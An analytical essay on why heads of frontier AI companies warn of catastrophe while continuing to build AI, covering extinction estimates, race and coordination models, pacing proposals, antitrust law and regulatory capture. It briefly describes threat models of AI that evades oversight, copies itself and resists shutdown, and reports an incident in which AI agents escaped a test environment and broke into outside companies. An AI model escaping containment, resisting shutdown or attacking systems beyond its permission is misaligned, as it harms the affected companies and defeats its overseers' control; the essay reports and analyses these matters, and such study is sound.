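# Why AI leaders warn of catastrophe while continuing to build AI

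## The warnings, the conduct and the explanations offered

The heads of several frontier AI companies, which train the most capable AI models, warn publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe, and some say it could cause human extinction. These leaders continue to build the technology, quickly and at great expense. The companies are mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet; and Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, which makes Grok.

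AI leaders warn of existential risk, meaning a danger that could kill all humans or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) groups these fears into two broad kinds. People could use very powerful AI as a weapon, for example to create biological or chemical agents, or they could lose control of an AI that evades oversight, copies itself and resists shutdown. Many researchers worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build stronger successors faster than humans can understand them.

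Businesses tend to play down the harm their products might do. When the leaders of AI companies first issued a joint warning, Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, noted their "unusual position" of arguing that a technology they were racing to build posed grave risks and needed tighter rules. This raises the question of why they build it.

### The warnings

The warnings predate the companies' AI products. In 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote the line in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, a web supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In March 2023 more than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling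 for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. Few people at the leading AI companies signed it.

Two months later, the companies' own leaders signed a warning. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all three then chief executives. It also lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work on neural networks made modern AI possible. Nobody from Meta's leadership had signed.

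Roose reported that the statement had 22 words and more than 350 signers. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told him it was deliberately short because a long list of proposed remedies would have diluted the message. Hendrycks called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. Because the statement proposed no remedies, a chief executive could sign it and then approve a larger training run without breaking any commitment.

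Several leaders have estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe, which people in the field call p(doom). The best-known estimate is Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, but reports differ on what it measures, so it isn't a settled estimate of extinction. In 2024 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column gave it as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity". Scribner gives the same range as the chance of a "catastrophic outcome", which is a wider category. Asked for his number in an interview in September 2025, Amodei put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* took this to include serious misuse of AI and threats to the systems a society runs on, with the other 75 percent being the chance that things go "really, really well".

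Scribner reports an estimate of about 20 percent for Musk. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists Musk at 10 to 30 percent and Altman only at "above zero". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote in September 2026 that he sees a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

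Shendruk calls every such number a hunch with a percent sign attached. She points to a forecasting exercise that began in 2022, in which 169 experts and practised forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. In nearly every group the answers ranged from zero to about 75 percent, and the highest group median was 4.75 percent. Hinton, whose own range is 10 to 20 percent, likewise told CNN that anyone who offers a figure is "really just making a wild guess". The numbers are very poor measures of the danger. They are more useful as evidence of what a person believes, or wants others to think he believes, which is what matters for the puzzle about the leaders. Someone who sincerely puts the chance of disaster at even 10 percent should explain why he is helping to build AI.

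The warnings grew more urgent in 2026. In January, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, but asked only for limited rules. On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had previously worked, of "gambling with our lives". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts by AI company staff who agreed with him, including Hubinger.

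Four days later Amodei published an essay that called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting development. Musk wrote "Dario is right" within an hour, Altman agreed early in the afternoon, and Hassabis agreed in the evening (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Musk had also signed the letter of March 2023, although Berkowitz writes that he stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. The four endorsed slightly different things. Altman promised to let in independent evaluators, while Hassabis approved the direction and said that the details "need working through" (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown (ABC News, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, 2026).

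On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind spoke publicly again within hours of one another. Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman now wanted shared limits on how far AI is allowed to exceed human intelligence.

### What continued

The industry grew unusually fast during these years. In September 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that it was spending "hundreds of billions" of dollars to speed up development. Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the most detailed warnings, is also the clearest case of growth. In an interview transcribed by Singju Post, Amodei said that revenue had reached $100 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, and was running well above $4 billion by the middle of 2025. *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup* (Shibu, 2025) reported that investors valued the company at $183 billion in September 2025. A year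 later, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that its coming public share sale could value it at $2 trillion, about eleven times as much.

In March 2023 Musk signed the letter asking for a pause, and by the following year he was rushing to release Grok. By then OpenAI was showing Sora, a tool that makes video from a line of text, to selected testers. The Business Times observed that a coordinated slowdown has little precedent in an industry used to releasing one product after another.

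The September calls changed some of this. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic pushed back its release schedule and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks. It added that eleven weeks after Amodei's essay there were no new laws and no real enforcement, and that the models were still getting stronger. On 26 October, Anthropic's prospectus became public. A company must file this document before selling shares to the public, and is legally liable for false or misleading statements in it. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the prospectus's warning that the technology on which the company's revenue depends could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

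None of the leaders who back pacing has promised to stop building AI. Altman said in September that progress would remain rapid, only slower than it might have been. So it is not quite fair to accuse them of ignoring their own advice. But they are helping to create a risk they rate so high, and that needs explaining.

### Four explanations

The most charitable explanation is that the leaders believe in the danger but are trapped in a race. They would then be in a coordination failure, in which each party does what is best for itself given what the others do, and all end up worse off than if they had agreed. This explanation usually comes with the replacement argument, the claim that stopping would change little, or make things worse, because someone else would do the same work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because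 authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

One explanation is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. On this view, AI leaders warn of catastrophe because alarmed legislators will write rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. Economists call it "raising rivals' costs" when a company gains an advantage through rules that burden its competitors more than itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, makes this charge against Amodei's proposals, which he describes as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb".

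According to the marketing explanation, talk of danger is advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful and so worth buying and investing in. Axios reported that many people read Hubinger's post as "fear marketing" in the weeks before Anthropic's share sale. A variant treats the warnings as a distraction. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that they draw public attention away from data centres and military AI, and Shendruk adds fraud, blackmail and the question of who profits.

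The fourth explanation, moral licensing and self-serving belief, does not require anyone to be deceitful. Moral licensing is the tendency to feel freer to do something questionable after doing something good. A leader who has warned the public and paid for safety research may feel entitled to carry on. A self-serving belief is sincere but shaped by what is convenient to believe. The Axios editor Scott Rosenberg, quoted in the 2024 *Behind the Curtain* column, pointed out that both those who expect salvation from AI and those who expect ruin hold a view of its power that puts their own work "at the center of the universe".

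These explanations can be true at the same time. A chief executive may fear AI, believe he cannot stop alone, and still be pleased that the rules he asks for would hurt a smaller competitor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to letting him set the pace because Anthropic is winning the race and has told investors of a $30 trillion market.

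The same explanation doesn't have to apply to every leader. Musk, Hassabis and Altman run different businesses and have asked for different things, and Zuckerberg has resisted the slowdown that the others support. A leader's motives can also change. Altman had no chatbot to sell when he wrote about the end of humanity in 2015, so marketing is a poor explanation for that warning, though it might be a better explanation for something he says now.

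### Sincerity, truth and convenience

A leader's sincerity does not determine whether his warning is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point against people who dismiss the danger because they distrust the executives. They argue that whether the danger is real does not depend on whether talking about it is profitable, so one has to study the technology to find out. They add that researchers with no company to promote were giving the same warning years before these companies existed.

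That seems right, except that motive does matter to anyone who relies on the leaders' testimony. Someone who believes in the danger only because Altman or Amodei says so should become less confident on learning that they would have said it anyway, while someone who has worked through the technical arguments has no such reason to reconsider. Nor would proof that all these leaders are afraid establish that the danger is real, since people who know a subject well can still be wrong about it.

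Whether a leader's belief is sincere is also a separate question from whether it is convenient. A worried leader who keeps building has to believe at least that AI is very dangerous and that the world is safer with his company in the race than without it. The first belief seems awkward for a businessman, but the second is very convenient, because it lets him do what he already wants to do. Amodei states a version of the second when he says that he and his colleagues founded Anthropic on the theory that it could make the overall risk from AI lower than if it did not exist. He may well be right, but a person could hold that belief honestly and still hold it partly because the alternative was to give up his life's work.

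### Evidence that can tell the explanations apart

Much of the public argument goes wrong at the same place. Someone finds a fact that fits a favourite explanation and stops there, without asking whether it fits the others equally well. A fact counts in favour of one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

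odds after the fact = odds before × (probability of the fact if A is true ÷ probability of the fact if B is true)

If the fraction in brackets equals 1, even a striking fact changes nothing. Because the four explanations can overlap, it is simplest to consider one motive at a time, for example by comparing a leader who fears the danger (A) with one who does not (B).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80 percent of frightened leaders would sign the 2023 statement, and that 60 percent of unworried ones would too, since signing is easy and looks responsible. The ratio of these rates is about 1.3, so an observer who began at even odds should end up only 57 percent confident that a given signer is afraid. The signature is close to cheap talk, a statement that requires no sacrifice and that an insincere speaker could therefore make as easily as a sincere one.

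A costly signal is an act that requires too much sacrifice for an insincere person to bother with. Suppose 40 percent of frightened leaders would give up a large part of their commercial lead for safety, but only 5 percent of unworried ones would. Seeing a leader do it makes the odds that the leader is frightened eight times higher, which raises the same observer's estimate from 50 percent to 89 percent. Seeing a leader decline lowers the estimate only to about 39 percent, because on these numbers most frightened leaders would decline too.

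That lopsidedness undermines a challenge that Sacks issued on the night of 12 September 2026. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". A company that wanted only favourable rules would refuse, since it would benefit from the rules only if they bound its rivals. A sincere company in a coordination failure might well refuse too, because slowing down alone would hand the lead to someone less careful. Refusal is therefore poor evidence for either account. Acceptance would be much better evidence, because it would be hard to explain why a company that sought only favourable rules would slow down alone at a real loss. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small step of this kind, and its strength as evidence depends on how much the company lost by waiting.

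## Coordination failure: why a worried leader may still race

A person can fear that AI may cause a catastrophe and still help build it without being dishonest or confused. If his rivals will build it whatever he does, going slowly could lose him his influence while adding very little safety. A simple game-theoretic model makes this reasoning exact and shows which of its assumptions matter.

### A two-company game

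Suppose two equally able companies must each choose whether to develop AI slowly or fast. In this example, which uses invented numbers, winning the race is worth 100 to a company, losing is worth 20, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both. The chance of catastrophe is 2 percent if both go slowly, 15 percent if only one goes fast, and 25 percent if both go fast. A company that goes fast alone wins 90 percent of the time. If both choose the same speed, each is equally likely to win.

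expected value = chance of no catastrophe × (chance of winning × 100 + chance of losing × 20)

If both go slowly, each can expect 0.98 × (50 + 10) = 58.8. If both go fast, each can expect 0.75 × 60 = 45. If only one goes fast, it can expect 0.85 × (90 + 2) = 78.2, and its slow rival 0.85 × (10 + 18) = 23.8.

Going fast raises a company's expected value from 58.8 to 78.2 if its rival goes slow, and from 23.8 to 45 if its rival goes fast. Racing is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. Both companies race and end up with 45 each, when they could have had 58.8 each by both going slow. The chance of catastrophe is now 25 percent, although both companies would have preferred 2 percent and neither has made a mistake. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) and *Why AI's Biggest Rivals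 Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (Martin, 2026) both apply the term to the AI companies.

Using that name is a little hasty, because small changes in the numbers produce a different game. The table shows the original game and two variants that each change one number. An outcome is stable if neither company would gain by changing its speed alone.

| Version | Both slow | Both fast | Fast against a slow rival | Slow against a fast rival | Stable outcome |
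|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 58.8 | 45 | 78.2 | 23.8 | Both fast |
| Losing is worth 80 | 88.2 | 67.5 | 83.3 | 69.7 | Both slow |
| Catastrophe is worth −200 | 54.8 | −5 | 48.2 | −6.2 | Both slow, or both fast |

When losing is worth 80, going slowly is always better, even though the technology is exactly as dangerous as before. The only difference is that each company minds less if the other one wins. The race therefore depends on distrust of rivals or on wanting the prize for oneself, and the game's payoffs are the same for either motive.

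When a catastrophe is worth −200 and losing is again worth 20, each company would rather go slowly if the other does, and race if the other races. A verified agreement would be enough here, since a company that could see its rival going slowly would have no reason to cheat. In the original game, a company gains 19.4 by racing against a rival that keeps its word, so an agreement would need both verification and a penalty larger than that gain.

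In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). A company facing the original payoffs could not honestly promise this unless it would be penalized for breaking its word, but a company that fears catastrophe enough could promise it without the threat of a penalty.

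An agreement among worried companies is not enough if another company isn't worried. Suppose one company values catastrophe at −200 and its rival values it at 0. The rival will race whatever the first company does. The worried company then gets −5 by racing and −6.2 by going slowly, so it races too. Mark Zuckerberg's opposition to a coordinated slowdown puts the other companies in roughly this position, which gives a sincere leader a reason to want a government to set the rule.

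If catastrophe is worth less than −212, going slowly is better even against a rival that races. Anyone who talks seriously about human extinction presumably thinks it more than twice as bad as winning is good, so by these numbers he should slow down alone. But the game assumes that one company's restraint cuts the danger a lot, from 25 percent to 15 percent. If it cut the danger only to 24 percent, a leader would have to put catastrophe below about −2,370 before slowing down alone made sense. So the more a leader fears extinction, the more his case for racing depends on the belief that his own restraint would achieve almost nothing, or would make matters worse.

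### Formal models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

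A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. On this scale, the companies in the game above had an enmity of 0.8 when losing was worth 20 and 0.2 when losing was worth 80.

In the simplest case no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose one of n teams trims its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. Teams stop trimming where the gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/n, which gives:

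s = μ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if this comes to more than 1

The parameter μ measures how much skill counts relative to corner-cutting. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With two teams, halving the enmity eliminates the danger. A higher μ also reduces the danger.

More information about capabilities can increase the danger. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the model's formulas give a chance of disaster of zero if no team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each team knows its own, and 42 percent if everyone knows everyone's. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a team that learns a rival is close behind. But if enmity is low and skill matters little, open information can be safer than private information. More teams usually mean more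 danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are many teams.

These teams make one choice and never see how the others respond. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two profit-maximising firms change speed at any moment. Safety work advances at a constant rate, and danger begins when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which racing would bring on a disaster:

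- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.

Here g is the speed of safety work as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α is how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. If g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two borders are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a hazard of 0.9, in which a firm with a small lead considers slowing down while its rival races on. Slowing is worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, and racing at once is worth 0.3448. Racing is worth only about 1.5 percent more, but that is enough to make the leader race.

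In this model, the firms can keep to a safe pace because each knows that cheating would set off a permanent race. Secrecy weakens that threat, since a firm with a hidden internal AI model can build up a lead before anyone reacts. Openness therefore helps cooperation here, whereas it mostly did harm in the 2013 model. The newer result seems the better guide to an agreement between AI companies, which watch and respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh also point out that firms would find a safe pace easier to sustain if they cared about society's losses, so sincere fear ought to make a race less likely, even if it doesn't rule one out.

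*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate this effect by modeling the period between AI that automates AI engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they would take 69 months, with a chance of about 4 percent. Racing is faster and riskier because each company bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, and each hopes to take the prize from the others. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference in risk, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes these two incentives. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead, the contest accounts for 44 percent.

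These figures aren't estimates, because the 18 months and the 75 percent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the companies race at an assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that rivalry drives Anthropic or OpenAI. It does show that rivalry could create a very large gap between what companies do and what they would jointly choose.

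### The replacement argument and the race to the top

A leader who believes his own restraint would achieve little is relying on the replacement argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic's June essay, as Felstead quotes it, said that a unilateral pause "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It added that a slowdown which let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. Many others could take such a leader's place. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level AI in 37 countries, including several whose developers dismissed safety concerns.

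Every company can use this argument. Felstead observes that each may believe itself more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should keep going, but they can't all be the most careful. It is also easy to confuse "someone else would continue" with "nothing would change". Very few of those 72 programmes could have replaced a leading American company within a year or two. In Gan's model, when one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals also slow down, though only part of the way, so the industry gets some of the safety that a common rule would bring, but much less than all of it. Gan warns that rivals' responses depend on how the prize works, so this is not a result to rely on heavily.

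Amodei has a further reason for staying in, which he calls a "race to the top" and described most fully in his November 2026 essay. Anthropic would show that careful development is possible and use competition to make others copy it. Rivals could adopt its published safety techniques, and the best researchers would prefer a responsible employer. Amodei says he asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such messages those companies become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the phrase means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

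One objection is that a leading company speeds up the race it deplores. Amodei grants this, writing that the strategy works best for the company in front, because it has more influence over the others, and that being in front "also accelerates the field". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, explain that if capabilities arrive sooner, researchers have less time to study systems at each level before the next level comes. Safety work is then further behind at every stage, even if the total effort is large.

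Amodei's reply is that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that Anthropic's record supports the strategy on balance. This could be true, but nobody has measured the strategy's benefits or its harms. His recruiting story is his own account of his company's influence, and it concerns practices that rivals can easily copy. Slowing down would set a rival back in a way that publishing a safety policy does not, so competition for recruits seems least likely to spread the restraint that matters most here. In September, Amodei himself concluded that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that the companies also had to slow down. This doesn't refute the race to the top, but he is conceding that it has not been sufficient.

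Another objection is that the founders helped to create the race they are now caught in. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared what would happen if Google, which had bought DeepMind the year before, controlled the technology. Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 to develop AI more safely. Musk founded xAI in 2023. Each time, founders who were worried about the existing competitors added another one. In Gan's model, and in most cases in Armstrong and colleagues' model, an additional competitor makes the race more dangerous. OpenAI also showed every large technology company how much money was at stake when it released ChatGPT in November 2022.

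The founders can answer that powerful AI was coming anyway, that the field would have been worse without people who took the danger seriously, and that who started the race doesn't affect what they should do now. The last point is right, because if one company quitting would achieve nothing today, that is true whoever was to blame. But the history does affect how far to trust the founders' judgement, because they have repeatedly predicted that one more careful company would make the race safer, and they now use the same prediction to justify carrying on.

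### Attempts to coordinate in 2026

If a coordination failure keeps AI leaders racing, we would expect them to look for a way to slow down together. Felstead notes that no company paused after the open letter of March 2023 called for a pause, since none could be confident that the others would follow. In June 2026 Anthropic raised the idea again, saying that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted this with an OpenAI report published a day earlier, which held that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must decide the rules.

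On 28 July employees of the rival companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The statement describes a coordination failure in which each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

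OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the open letter. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports 1,224 signatures a day after publication and reproduces a rough count from the first evening, when 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed. He admires the wording because people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that it was time for one. Nate Soares, whom he quotes, thinks the statement is soft for a similar reason. Soares argues that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, someone would close it at once. The statement asked no company to give anything up, so signing it commits a chief executive to almost nothing. The statement is better evidence that many of the people doing the work see themselves as stuck.

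Some state legislators were less willing to wait for the federal government. On 3 September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on the companies to immediately negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves that outsiders could verify. The legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act.

Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed: AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown a swarm of agents pursuing a goal that nobody had set them. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over much of the internet. He also explained why he had thought a pause pointless in 2023. The models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, whereas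 an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company admits embedded evaluators, meaning outside safety assessors with employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

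The plan fits the logic of the game fairly well. Evaluators supply the verification, and Anthropic could admit them without falling far behind its rivals. Limits on speed would put it at a serious disadvantage if its rivals refused them, so Amodei made those limits conditional on what others did. In November he added an outline of the legislation he wanted.

American competition law is an obstacle to the second step. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the harms and benefits of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a joint pause could fall into this class because it is formally a promise among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. An appeal to safety might not help, since the Supreme Court in *National Society of Professional Engineers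 v. United States* rejected the argument that price competition was too dangerous to the public.

The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that stops on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement with anyone. A scheme in which each company contracts separately with a common auditor is easier to defend than a formal pact. But the commitments, notice to other parties, verification and penalties that make a pause hold would also prove in court that an illegal agreement existed. A law requiring companies to stop at set thresholds would remove most of the problem, because companies obeying it would not be conspiring.

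Four consumers soon filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an agreement to slow down AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged injury as potential harm to paying subscribers.

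AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, which the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

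Ferguson's suspicion is understandable, but his inference is poor, because a sincere company in a coordination failure would want a rule to bind its rivals and permission to agree with them in the meantime, just as a cartel would. Felstead takes the legal obstacle seriously but still opposes a general exemption, preferring a narrow one with conditions that stop it from covering ordinary collusion. The obstacle explains why companies have not signed a pact, but it doesn't prevent any of them from slowing down alone.

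On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model, companies race as fast as before because each still gains as much from speeding up. More safety work would help, but far less than a common pace. If every company raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75 to about 54 percent. The accord may make it easier to check what companies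 do, but they have not yet agreed on a common speed.

There has been less progress abroad. In September, when President Trump hosted a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline could keep one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not reveal how fast the other side is developing AI. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported in the same month that China was calling the idea of pacing a "Cold War tactic". Amodei's plan gives Beijing some grounds for suspicion, since it combines coordination on safety with continued American export controls. A country that expects an agreement to keep it in second place has little reason to join. No AI agreement so far resembles the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty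 that bound rival producers of ozone-destroying chemicals.

### Charles Prince and Joseph Rotblat

In July 2007 Charles Prince, the chief executive of Citigroup, gave a famous description of this kind of trap. Asked about the bank's lending for company buyouts, he told the *Financial Times* that things would be complicated when the music stopped, but that "as long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance". He later told the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that one bank could not stop such lending alone and keep its business. Henry Paulson, then Treasury secretary, recalls in his memoir *On the Brink* that Prince asked at a dinner in June 2007 whether regulators could order the banks not to take such risks.

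Prince resigned in November 2007 as Citigroup faced billions of dollars of losses, mostly on mortgage investments rather than the loans he had been talking about. His case shows that a chief executive can see a danger, add to it and ask the government to stop him, in the same summer. It doesn't show that he had no choice, because he was paid to keep lending, and a banker who simply preferred the profits could have given the same explanation.

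The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, because he feared that Hitler would get one first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their effort, he left Los Alamos. Almost all his colleagues stayed, although fear of a German bomb had brought many of them there too. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat gave several reasons why they stayed. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some colleagues thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide what to do with the result.

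The fear of a German bomb was sincere and reasonable when the project began, but the work continued after that fear was gone. The comparison is uncomfortable for the AI companies but incomplete, because their competitors have not gone away. No single intelligence report could end this race as one ended Rotblat's. With so many companies and at least two governments involved, there will nearly always be some rival to point to, so a leader could believe the replacement argument for years without having to test it.

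### What a coordination failure predicts

If this is the main reason worried leaders keep building, they should favour rules that bind their own companies as tightly as anyone else's, including limits on speed and especially limits that would let rivals catch up. Support for audits and paperwork alone would be much weaker evidence. They should be willing to act alone when they would lose little ground, and more willing when they have a comfortable lead. They should sound as frightened in private as in public, and they should fear particular rivals as well as AI.

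The clearest prediction of this explanation is that a leader who says he would slow down if others verifiably did so will slow down once they can prove it and the law allows it. If he then finds a new reason to continue, as most of Rotblat's colleagues did, a coordination failure no longer explains why he continues.

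## Regulatory capture: how warnings could win favourable rules

AI leaders trapped in a race would want the government to restrain their rivals as well as themselves, but leaders who merely wanted fewer rivals would ask for much the same rules and might use the same frightening language. Economists have described lobbying to reduce competition in other industries for more than fifty years, so it is reasonable to ask whether it is happening in AI too.

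### From warning to advantage

The process starts when a company's warning creates public demand for rules. Legislators don't understand the technology well enough to write them, so they consult people who do, many of whom work for the company. The company then recommends rules that cost it less than they cost its competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to this because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and regulators know much less than the firms they regulate.

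A company can win favourable rules without lying. A company that tests its models in a certain way presumably thinks the method is good, and will say so when a senator's staff ask what the law should require. If the law then requires that method, the company has nothing to change, while its rivals may have to rebuild their testing from scratch.

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits from it. This happens because a few companies each have a lot to gain, while each member of the public loses too little to bother fighting. If a rule costs ten million customers $1 a year each and five companies share the proceeds equally, each company gains $2 million a year. Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: subsidies, restrictions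 on substitute products, fixed prices, and barriers against new competitors, which matter most for AI.

In a 1983 article, Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win public support. His example was American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they closed the legal competition for a day. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument and the bootleggers had a reason to pay for the campaign, though the two groups never had to meet.

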